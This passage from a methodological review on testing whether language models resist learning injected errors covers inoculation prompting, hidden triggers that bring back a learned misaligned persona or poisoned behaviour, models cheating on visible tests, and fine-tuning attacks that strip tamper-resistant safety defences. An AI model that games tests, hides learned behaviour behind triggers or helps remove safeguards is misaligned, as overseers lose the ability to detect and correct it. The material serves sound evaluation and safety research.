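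Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, under a system prompt that told it to speak Spanish. Without that prompt, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Without that prompt, it still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Wichers and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on programs that cheat by passing only the visible test, using training prompts that asked for such programs. This model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than one trained without the request.

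Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. This is another effect of starting probability, since the prompt makes the answer likely in advance. In line with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions drew out any cheating before training, so this measure could not be used to choose a prompt.

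A less favourable explanation is that the model learns the behaviour fully but shows it only when something like the training prompt is present. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (February 2026), Riché and Warncke, who had also worked on the paper by Tan and colleagues, tested this idea on seven set-ups from the two original papers. In most of them, a fixed but irrelevant training prompt, such as a statement about the planet Venus, also suppressed some of what the model had learned. Rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of times, so that no fixed phrase went with the behaviour, often brought the unwanted behaviour back. However, each condition had only one seed, and irrelevant prompts did not suppress anything in the Spanish-and-capitals experiment. Riché and Warncke conclude that dependence on the prompt explains part of the benefit, and that the size of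 this part varies between set-ups.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Hitler's biography. Every question asked for a particular format, and the inoculated models were trained under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with the same format but no system prompt, these models almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31 per cent of the time. With the training prompt restored, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, though the rates varied widely between seeds. The researchers excluded one of the ten runs, in which inoculation had failed from the start.

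Restoring the training prompt requires a control, because the prompt might produce the behaviour in any model. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model trained on bad medical advice under a "malicious, evil" prompt gave misaligned answers 36.8 per cent of the time when that prompt was restored. The original model, without this training, did so 39.7 per cent of the time under the same prompt, so this result was not evidence of hidden learning. The results did suggest hidden learning in a copy trained under irrelevant facts, such as the absence of mosquitoes in Iceland. It gave misaligned answers 22.6 per cent of the time when those facts were restored, compared with 0.2 per cent for the original model.

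The same experiment compared the models' activations with those of a copy trained on the bad advice without any system prompt. Without the training prompts, the inoculated models looked no closer to that misaligned copy than a model trained on correct advice did. With the prompts restored, the inoculated models' activations moved about halfway towards those of the misaligned copy, whether the prompt described the bad behaviour or was irrelevant. Activations measured under the wrong prompt can therefore mislead a tester, just as answers can.

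Proponents have evidence that inoculation does more than create a trigger. If a mismatch between training and test prompts were the whole explanation, any unusual training prompt should work equally well. In Wichers and colleagues' coding experiment, four unrelated instructions protected the model much less than requests to cheat did. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo that closely resembled a working prompt but did not mention the flaw in the code, and it failed to prevent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports that relevant prompts worked better than placebos, and that some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during the test, which a pure trigger would not explain.

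A trigger should also make a model more willing to misbehave on request. Wichers and colleagues found this in only two of the six models they tested. In the discussion under the announcement *Inoculation prompting*, a member of their project instead proposes that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the examples in the training data, so training need not strengthen its tendency to cheat. Tan and colleagues nevertheless accept that other system prompts can still draw out the behaviour fairly easily, and that some models may have learned to show it only in certain contexts.

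The evidence suggests that both effects occur, in proportions that vary between experiments. A perturbation test doesn't have to separate them, but it must include the training prompt as a test condition. Otherwise, an experimenter who trains under one system prompt and tests under another could mistake the effect of changing the prompt for resistance.

### How deeply has a false fact gone in?

A direct question is only one of many ways to test whether a model has learned an injected fact. Slocum and colleagues describe the "depth" of a belief by how far the model uses the fact in related contexts, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether the fact is represented in its activations like genuine knowledge. They tested 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

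For the 450°F cake, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, which tests whether it uses the fact in a practical task. They also asked about safety rules in bakery kitchens, where the temperature matters but the question doesn't mention it, and for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which takes several more steps of reasoning. Training on varied documents changed the answers to all three kinds of question for most facts. The fact-editing method AlphaEdit did poorly on these questions, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the rest. Asking only direct questions could therefore overstate how fully a model has adopted a fact, as it did with the false capitals.

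Challenging the model can produce a different result from asking it ordinary questions. In one challenge, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, which only slightly reduced its agreement with the false facts. In another, they showed the model a text containing the false claim and asked what was wrong with it. The model trained on the gravity claim could identify the inverse cube law as false in such a text, even though it used that law when solving physics problems. Whether that model "believes" the claim depends on which result one counts, so a report should give both.

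These tests also need a baseline, because the unmodified model already tended to agree with the false version of some of the plausible recent events. The scoring also left out answers that did not clearly favour either version, so the agreement rate could be high even when many answers were unclear.

Slocum and colleagues examined activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true from false statements by the activations they produce. They trained it on general knowledge, then applied it to the injected facts. For most facts, it classified the injected statement as true and the correct one as false. A harder test weakened this result. The researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and trained new probes to find the false ones, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. These probes identified most of the false facts, except the most plausible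 ones.

Even then, a detectable difference does not prove disbelief. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and a probe might detect traces of this wording. The researchers injected the true facts in the same way, which helps control for this problem but may not remove it.

### A low error rate for the wrong reason

A model can also avoid an injected answer because it has learned something about how the test works. Imam (2026) describes a related case in *Zuse*, a report on models that choose from a fixed list of options. The prompt included a document with planted notes that told the model which option to pick, and Imam trained the model to ignore them. After training, it followed the notes in 0.2 per cent of cases, down from 37.6 per cent, but it scored 81.7 per cent with the notes and only 75.6 per cent without them.

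An attack should not improve accuracy. Every note in the training data had named a wrong option, so the model could learn to rule that option out. On a four-option question, this would raise a guesser's score from 25 to 33 per cent. Imam then changed the training so that some notes named the correct option. The model now picked the named option 16.8 per cent of the time, compared with 9.6 per cent without a note, and the notes lowered its accuracy from 75.5 to 71.9 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two runs also differed in another part of the training data, but the gain under attack is still a clear warning sign.

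A multiple-choice test for wrong sums could have the same flaw if the options always include the answer that is one too high, which is never correct. A model can also give fewer wrong answers without giving more right ones, so testers should count correct answers directly. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation suppressed models' agreement with a user's false claim about a maths problem but rarely taught them to correct it.

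### A minimum set of readouts

For a test with wrong sums, the following checks would cover most of these problems. They all run on saved checkpoints, so they require more answers from the model but no training beyond the reference arm, which the test needs anyway.

| Readout | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Held-out sums in the exact training format, including any system prompt, and again in a neutral format | The model learned the error but shows it only under the training prompt |
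| The same sums with reasoning off and, if the model has it, on | Reasoning keeps a learned error out of the answers |
| Log-probabilities of the injected and correct answers | The error has become much more likely but is not yet the model's first choice |
| New wordings and tasks that use addition indirectly, such as a shopping bill | The direct questions miss an error that appears elsewhere, or exaggerate how far it has spread |
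| Separate counts of correct answers, injected answers, other errors and missing answers | A broken model or a shortcut explains the low adoption rate |
| The same questions for the reference arm and the original model, under every prompt | The prompt, or further training of any kind, causes the change |
| Two independent samples of answers from one checkpoint | Chance variation in the answers explains the change |

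The log-probabilities are most useful when the model answers immediately, because the probability of an answer given after reasoning also depends on the reasoning the model happened to write. Someone with access to the weights can add a probe, but it needs the same reference arm and prompts as the other tests. If the error is a false fact, the tests should also include a direct challenge.

These readouts can still miss a trigger the tester has not thought of. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who did not know which recipes were poisoned would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

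## Does resistance last when training continues or the recipe changes?

Suppose a model still adds correctly after 500 steps of training on wrong sums, and a full set of readouts shows no hidden learning. This result covers the adoption curve only up to step 500 and under one recipe. The model might adopt the error at step 600, or at step 100 with a higher learning rate.

### Delay and prevention

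To show that a model delays adoption, an experimenter needs to see the reference model cross the adoption threshold and the model under test cross it later, and both can happen within the experiment. No finite run can show prevention, or strong resistance, because the model might still cross the threshold after the run ends, but a run can rule out delays up to a certain length.

If resistance simply stretches the adoption curve, that size is easy to calculate. Let the resistant model at step t behave as the reference model did at step t/k, so that k is the slowdown. If the reference model crosses the threshold at step r, the resistant one crosses at step kr. A run of T steps without a crossing therefore shows only that

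k > T / r

If the reference model crosses the threshold at step 100, a run of 500 steps without a crossing rules out a slowdown of five times or less. A model that learns the error ten times more slowly would give the same result as one that never learns it. This calculation assumes a constant learning rate. Many recipes lower the rate towards zero, so the curve may level off only because the updates have become tiny.

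### Six defences over three epochs

Most of the evidence about longer training comes from harmful fine-tuning, where the injected behaviour is answering harmful requests. *A Few Steps Further*, by Zloczower and colleagues, surveys fifteen defences, most of which a developer can build into a model before releasing its weights. Some are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, for instance by training it to keep refusing after small changes to its weights or after a short simulated attack. Others let the model learn the behaviour but are meant to ruin its general abilities in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

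The researchers argue that each of these defences protects only against a limited attack, such as a few simulated steps, and that nothing maintains the protection once training has moved the model further than that. They tested this prediction by applying six of the defences to four open-weight models: Zephyr-7B-β, Qwen3-8B and the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers gave every defended model and its undefended original the same LoRA training on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers. Training lasted three epochs (3,375 steps of eight examples). They repeated it at three peak learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, which gave 72 defended runs and 12 undefended reference runs. They tested 21 checkpoints in each run, spaced more closely early in training. At each checkpoint, the model answered 1,000 held-out harmful requests, and a judging model scored each answer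 from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the request. The researchers measured capability as average accuracy on four general benchmarks, using 600 multiple-choice questions in total.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, and in most runs it rose within the first epoch, at the same stage of training as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference after three epochs, with the six defended models ending between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

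Counting any final score above the starting score as failure includes very small increases, the smallest of the 72 being only 0.022. Comparing the defended models with the undefended ones is more informative, and the differences vary a lot. The clear exception to the general pattern was the VAA defence on Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. That model was also less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on the benchmarks, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr.

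Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting with only one seed, and they note that the three learning rates are separate settings, not repeats. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all 72 runs, but one seed per setting is too few to rank two defences that ended close together. They also used only one harmful dataset and one training objective. They acknowledge that their budget was finite, so they can't say whether VAA would hold on Zephyr under a longer attack.

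The learning-rate schedule makes both ends of the curves hard to interpret. The rate rose from zero over the first 337 steps, so the early checkpoints do not show how soon a shorter run could have made the model harmful, as the researchers acknowledge. Because the rate then fell for the rest of the run, a curve that flattens near step 3,375 could reflect a lasting limit on adoption or just a learning rate close to zero.

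### Why capability belongs beside harmfulness

Four of the runs at the highest learning rate show how much the second measurement changes the interpretation:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
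| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine clearly failed in its run, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is supposed to make a model collapse under harmful training, but the CTRAP model lost only about an eighth of its capability while becoming very harmful.

For VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness fell late from 0.363 to 0.241, probably because the model had become too damaged to write useful answers, harmful or not. Its capability ended near the level of guessing on four-option questions. A tester who plotted only harmfulness would mistake the fall for recovery.

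The VAA result on Zephyr is harder to interpret because the model may resist harmful training or may be slow to learn anything. Testing a control behaviour would help to distinguish these explanations.

Whether a collapse counts as resistance depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants to deny attackers a useful model can call it a success, as Rosati, Zeng and colleagues explicitly do. But in a test with wrong sums, a collapse doesn't count as resistance.

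### Changing the learning rate

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* also contains a useful comparison of older defences across learning rates. The table below gives the average number of steps, over three seeds, that the undefended model and two defended ones, RepNoise and TAR, needed to relearn enough hazardous biology to pass 60 per cent on the test:

| Learning rate | Undefended | RepNoise | TAR |
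|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10⁻⁶ | 93 | Not within 510 | Not within 510 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 33 | 66 |

At the three higher rates, the TAR model crossed the threshold after three to seven times as many steps as the undefended model. At the lowest rate, it had not crossed after 510 steps, and its average score had risen only from 29 to 31 per cent. The undefended model took 93 steps to cross at that rate, so the formula above gives only a lower bound of 5.5 times for the slowdown. All four rows are compatible with a delay of roughly three to seven times, but a tester who tried only the lowest rate could not have distinguished that delay from prevention.

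RepNoise also resisted at the lowest rate, but at the next two rates it took only ten steps longer than the undefended model. Even these small delays may overstate the defences' effect, because the undefended model started at 48 per cent and needed a smaller increase than RepNoise, which started at 33 per cent, or TAR.

### Ordinary changes that overturned published results

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had earlier re-examined the same two defences, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions towards random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR first scrambles the representations of hazardous knowledge in a similar way, then trains the model against simulated attacks.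 Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

Qi and colleagues attacked the released models only by fine-tuning, which both defences were meant to withstand. Both defences were sensitive to the random seed, but several changes unrelated to chance also mattered.

In one test, the researchers replaced the developers' own training code with a widely used public trainer, keeping the model, data and listed settings the same. RepNoise then became as vulnerable as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat, and attacks on TAR succeeded more consistently. The programs differed in small ways, including which tokens counted towards the loss in the RepNoise tests, so two laboratories can report identical settings without having run the same training.

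The learning-rate schedule also mattered. Attacks on TAR sometimes failed under the original schedules, but with a new one the model recovered most of its hazardous knowledge in every run. Qi and colleagues found that the loss jumped suddenly in the first few steps of the original runs, and that the new schedule largely removed this jump. They suspect that TAR's protection depended on this early instability. If so, some of the apparent resistance came from training runs that broke down near the start.

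TAR's developers had already reported that LoRA largely defeated the defence, but only 2 of their 28 attacks used LoRA, and their main table gave the average. If 26 attacks left a score at 28 per cent and two raised it to 65, the average would still be below 31. An average depends on which recipes the tester included, so the worst result should appear beside it.

The prompt format changed the result even without further training. The usual procedure for the hazardous-biology test gives the model a bare question and picks the most probable of the four answer letters. The first released TAR model scored about 25 per cent this way, the level of guessing. Qi and colleagues instead put the question in the model's chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers identify the chosen option from the full reply. The model then scored above 45 per cent.

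Finally, Qi and colleagues changed the training data. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model regained much of its hazardous knowledge after training on text about subjects that the defence was designed not to affect. They argue that neither defence had really removed the harmful knowledge, because training on unrelated text shouldn't restore knowledge that a model no longer has.

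Further training on ordinary text might likewise bring out wrong sums that the model had seemed to resist. As a small example, Tian and Rizoiu's Qwen models gave more false answers after training on data that left out the countries concerned.

### The reply from TAR's developers

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) responded to these criticisms in a revised version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They had found that the data meant to preserve TAR's ordinary abilities contained a significant amount of the material the defence was supposed to suppress, so they cleaned the data and retrained the models with the same method. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the chat format no longer raised the new model's score.

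However, the correction made the model's answers less coherent. In a longer version of their paper, Qi and colleagues asked each model 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and used a second language model to measure the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one, whose answers were often nonsense.

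Both TAR models also did badly on other tasks. The corrected model scored 55 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 66 per cent for the undefended model. On maths word problems it scored 5 per cent, compared with 74. Multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of answer letters can miss this kind of damage because the model doesn't have to write anything. *A Few Steps Further* measures capability in the same way, so it would be useful to add a test of free writing.

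Tamirisa and colleagues also scaled back their claim. The revised paper describes resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning, and most of its attacks last 500 steps. They report that the protection was consistent up to step 500 but varied between runs by step 1,000, and they accept that attackers can eventually get around it.

There is still evidence of a real gain from TAR. Across 26 attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2 per cent on the hazardous-biology test afterwards, while four other defences scored between 61 and 66 and the undefended model scored 70.5. But whenever this score stayed low after an attack, the model's accuracy on other subjects was low too. The researchers consider this acceptable because they see preserving general ability as the attacker's problem. However, it means the 35.2 per cent partly reflects damage to the model, which makes it weaker evidence that a working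 model resists relearning.

One of their own experiments fits well with the idea that the defence delays an attack. They varied the length of the simulated attacks used to build the defence from 8 to 64 steps, then attacked each resulting model for 1,000 steps. Longer simulated attacks kept the loss high for longer before it fell. Defenders can apparently get a longer delay by using more computation, but an attacker can respond by training for longer.

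Tamirisa and colleagues also fine-tuned the biology-protected model on harmless economics texts, which raised its economics score by five points and its hazardous-biology score by only two. This result and Qi and colleagues' seemingly contradictory result with harmless text can both be correct within the range each team tested, because Tamirisa and colleagues used different text and a learning rate a tenth as high.

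### How far to extend the test, and what to claim

A defence that works against a weak attack can fail against a strong one. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2 per cent of the training data was harmful. Tuning one of them, Booster, reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, every model tested had a harmfulness of 0.82 or higher with either defence. The two attacks differed in both length and the share of harmful data, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

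Resistance to the weak attack is still useful because, as Qi and colleagues note, a safeguard that survives accidental damage, such as a customer's harmless fine-tuning, has value even if a determined attacker can remove it. But it is a mistake to report such a result as general resistance. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which Casper and others observed that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

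Resistance over a large number of steps also means little without the rest of the recipe. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models pretrained on data without hazardous biology resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning. When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned one of these filtered models at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it had not passed 60 per cent on their test after 510 steps, but at 3 × 10⁻⁵ it passed after about 126. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because they may have used different training texts and questions, but they show why a claim of resistance should include the learning rates, the data and the threshold as well as the number of steps.

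For a test with wrong sums, the experimenter should therefore train the reference model first, note when it adopts the error, and train the other model for several times as long. Ruling out a tenfold slowdown takes a run at least ten times as long as the reference model needed. If the adoption curve seems to have levelled off, the experimenter can double the training and check that adoption doesn't rise. Zloczower and colleagues take this check from research on adversarial examples, where testers double the number of attack iterations. The learning rate should not decay towards zero during the added training.

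The experimenter should repeat the comparison at several learning rates, including some at which the reference model learns quickly without losing capability. If the rate is so low that even the reference model doesn't adopt the error, the comparison provides no evidence of resistance. Repeating at least one comparison with different training software would also be sensible.

The claim can then stay close to what was tested. For example, a report might say, "With 10 per cent wrong sums and learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, the model stayed below 10 per cent adoption for 2,000 steps and kept its accuracy on unrelated tasks. The reference model passed 10 per cent within 200 steps at every rate." This would support at least a tenfold delay under those conditions, but not the claim that the model can't learn the error.

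## How far can a single seed or a small test set mislead?

Even a claim limited to one recipe can depend on luck. Nguyen and colleagues provide a clear example in a comparison of RepNoise with BECON, their own method for making the loss on harmful data flatter and more unevenly curved. To save computation, they first attacked each defended model with only one seed. After 20 epochs of harmful training, the RepNoise model gave harmful answers to 15.74 per cent of 699 malicious questions, and the BECON model to 27.47 per cent. RepNoise looked clearly more resistant until they ran two more seeds:

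| Harmful answers (%) | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |

The second and third seeds both favour BECON, and so does the average, by 6.8 points. But three seeds don't settle the order either. The standard error of the difference is

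√(14.84²/3 + 1.66²/3) ≈ 8.6 points

A 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way when there are many runs. Three runs give such a rough estimate of the spread that Welch's method, which allows the two arms to vary by different amounts, uses about 4.2 standard errors instead. The interval is therefore 6.8 ± 36 points, so the data are compatible with BECON being much better or much worse.

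With 699 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is only about 1.8 points, so the size of the test set doesn't explain why two of the RepNoise runs were 28.6 points apart. These results are evidence that RepNoise varies more between runs, and weaker evidence that it is worse on average.

### Where the chance comes from

Fine-tuning starts from a trained checkpoint, so most of the weights begin at the same values in every run. The seed still determines the order of the training data and, with LoRA, the initial values of some of the added weights. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes both effects and notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

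The order of the data determines when the model trains on the injected examples. If a tenth of the texts are wrong sums and each batch holds eight texts, about 43 per cent of batches contain no wrong sum. After 100 steps, a model has trained on about 80 wrong sums on average, with a standard deviation of 8 or 9. Plotting adoption against the number of injected examples removes the noise from this variation in count, but not the effect of when the examples appear in training. Souly and colleagues found that errors that arrive when the learning rate is near zero have little effect.

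Other sources of chance enter when the experimenter builds the data or tests the model:

| Source of chance | What averages it out |
|---|---|
| Starting values of the LoRA weights | More runs |
| Order of the data, and so the position of the injected examples | More runs |
| Which training questions receive wrong answers | More runs, each with a new draw |
| Choice of test prompts | More prompts |
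| Random sampling of the model's answers | More answers per prompt, or more prompts |
| Random mistakes by the judge | Repeated judgements, or more prompts |

Systematic mistakes by the judge don't average out over more runs. If the judge misses a quarter of the adopted answers in every arm, every arm's measured adoption rate falls by a quarter, and so do the differences between arms.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to remove sampling noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the noise from the choice of prompts. For example, if a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, always taking its most likely answer turns each chance into 0 or 1, which triples their variance. When the answer is a single token and involves no reasoning, the tester can use the probability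 of the injected answer as the score, which removes the sampling noise without changing the temperature.

### More prompts or more runs?

Suppose that an experimenter trains R runs of one arm and tests each on n independent prompts. Let σ_b² be the variance of the true adoption rate between runs, and σ_w² the variance of single answers within a run. For an answer that either shows the error or doesn't, σ_w² is about a(1 − a), where a is the adoption rate. The variance of the arm's mean is then

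Var = σ_b²/R + σ_w²/(R × n)

The number of prompts appears only in the second term, so adding prompts never reduces the first. For example, let the adoption rate average 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs:

| Runs | Prompts per run | Standard deviation of the arm's mean |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30 | 10.2 points |
| 1 | 500 | 5.5 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 100 | 3.1 points |
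| 5 | 500 | 2.4 points |

Going from 500 to 5,000 prompts barely helps a single run. Spreading the same 500 prompts over five runs helps much more.

The tester also cannot estimate σ_b² from one run, because one run yields only one adoption rate. An error bar calculated from that run's prompts covers only the second term. It shows how precisely the tester has measured that trained model, but not how much the adoption rate would change if somebody trained the model again.

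The formula assumes that each run gets its own prompts, but all runs usually use the same ones. Sharing prompts makes comparisons more precise. However, if the prompts are unrepresentative, they affect every run, and adding runs can't correct the resulting error.

If training one run takes as much compute as testing C prompts, the best number of prompts per run is √(C × σ_w²/σ_b²). In the example, σ_w²/σ_b² is 0.24/0.0025 = 96. If C is 10,000, the experimenter should use about 980 prompts per run and use the remaining compute for more runs.

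While fine-tuning models to reason in Greek for *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent several weeks interpreting small differences in accuracy without accounting for variation between seeds, and built five new training sets in the process. They then retrained one LoRA recipe with three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent on 1,000 Greek questions. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured. They estimated that variation between runs was about twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error that a test of this size implies.

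Most of the drop came from logic questions, where the weak run scored 35.6 per cent and the other two scored 56.2 and 54.0. The weak run also left out the requested answer format much more often. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek, the behaviour the training was meant to teach. A perturbation test could likewise have a stable adoption rate but unstable accuracy, or the reverse, so the experimenter should estimate the noise separately for each measure.

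### When the seed changes less than it should

Running several seeds helps only if they vary the training. The original RepNoise test code did not shuffle the data and always took the model's most likely answer, so repeating a test would have given the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores with this setup, then turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same training.

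They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score on hazardous biology only to about 45 per cent. The best new run of each attack scored above 60 per cent, close to the undefended model's score. The published numbers fell within the range of the new results, so they were correct but came from an unrepresentative sample of runs.

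Tamirisa and colleagues investigated this variation and found that, during data loading, a component of the Hugging Face training software had replaced their chosen seeds with a default. As a result, the test attacks used only data orders that had already occurred in the simulated attacks used to build the defence. The developers had therefore mistaken resistance to those orders for resistance to new ones.

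After fixing the fault, they ran one 1,000-step attack five times, each with a different data order, and only then saw that the runs varied beyond step 500. The revised results are averages over three seeds.

*Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, reports a milder version of the problem. Its seeds changed the initial weights but not the data order. The paper therefore calls its spread a lower bound and gives a one-line fix that seeds all the random number generators just before training. A simple check is to save the first few batches of each run and confirm that they differ between runs.

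### How much can a few runs show?

A rank test is a cautious way to compare two arms, because it uses only the order of the scores and needs no assumption about their distribution. With R runs per arm, there are C(2R, R) equally likely ways to divide the ranks between the arms if the arms don't really differ. The most extreme result is that every run of one arm beats every run of the other, which can happen in two ways. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

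p = 2 / C(2R, R)

The smallest two-sided p-value an exact permutation test can give is 0.33 with two runs per arm, 0.10 with three, 0.029 with four and 0.008 with five. With three runs per arm, even a perfect separation between the arms can't reach the usual 0.05 level. The RepNoise and BECON scores after 20 epochs give a p-value of 0.70.

A t-test on three runs can produce smaller p-values, but only by assuming that scores are roughly normally distributed, which three runs can't confirm. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that their low score reflects an occasional failure, affecting perhaps one run in three, more than ordinary scatter. If so, an average would describe neither the good runs nor the bad ones. Reporting every run's score or adoption curve is better than giving only a mean and standard deviation.

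Three runs also give a poor estimate of the noise itself. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points. From this they calculated that each arm would need about 11 seeds to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, 90 per cent of the time, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Both were more than they could run. But if scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 4.4 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 28, so detecting the larger effect could take as few as 3 seeds per arm or as many as 400.

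A few runs can be enough when the effect is large and the noise is small. Nguyen and colleagues tested one component of their method on Qwen2-7B, with three seeds on each of three tasks. The component lowered the share of harmful answers by 10.9 to 26.6 percentage points, and the standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.5 points. If the undefended model's results vary as little between seeds, the margin of error from a t-test is about 3.3 points, so even the smallest reduction is unlikely to be due to chance.

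### Three adoptions against seven

Suppose a tester trains two models on sums with wrong answers, then gives each model 30 held-out sums. Model A adopts the error on three of them and model B on seven, and the tester reports that B adopts it more than twice as often.

The simplest 95 per cent interval for A's rate would run from slightly below zero to 21 per cent, which is clearly wrong at the lower end. Wilson's formula avoids this problem:

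[a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval for the adoption rate is 3 to 26 per cent for model A and 12 to 41 per cent for model B. The same limits give an interval for the difference of −6 to +32 points. Fisher's exact test, which counts all the ways that ten adoptions could fall among the 60 answers, gives a p-value of 0.30. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

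With 300 sums each and the same rates, the difference would be 13 ± 6 points, and the tester could be confident that these two trained models differ. The tester still couldn't tell, however many sums were used, whether new runs of the two arms would differ in the same way.

### Pairing and clustering

The calculation for 30 sums treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but both models answered the same sums. Some sums are probably harder for both, and comparing the models sum by sum removes this shared variation. Miller gives the standard error of the paired difference as

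√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. If the standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, which doesn't follow from this formula. The same slip affects the calculation that an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points. The corrected figure is about 730, so Miller's advice to use at least 1,000 errs on the safe side.

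In the example with 30 sums, only the sums on which the models disagree help to separate them. If B adopted the error on all three sums where A did and on four others, there are four disagreements, all on sums where only B adopted the error. An exact test then gives a p-value of 0.125. If the models never adopted the error on the same sum, B alone adopted it on seven sums and A alone on three, and the p-value is 0.34. The totals are the same in both cases, so a report should include the paired counts.

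Paraphrases cause the opposite problem, because they make a test look larger than it is. Fifty false facts asked in ten wordings give 500 prompts but only 50 facts, and a model that has adopted a fact will probably show it in several wordings. If each fact has m wordings and their scores have correlation ρ, the true standard error is larger than the simple one by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten wordings per question and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the standard error is about 2.3 times what it would be if the prompts were independent, so 500 prompts are worth about 91 independent ones. In Miller's measurements on real models, correcting for this correlation multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on a reading test with many questions per passage, and by 1.88 on maths problems translated into several languages. Kaplan accounts for the correlation by resampling whole questions,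 each with all six of its wordings, when calculating intervals.

The same reasoning applies to runs, since all the answers from one run are affected by that run's random variation. Five runs with 500 prompts each are five clusters, and treating the 2,500 answers as independent will make the confidence intervals too narrow.

### The smallest detectable difference

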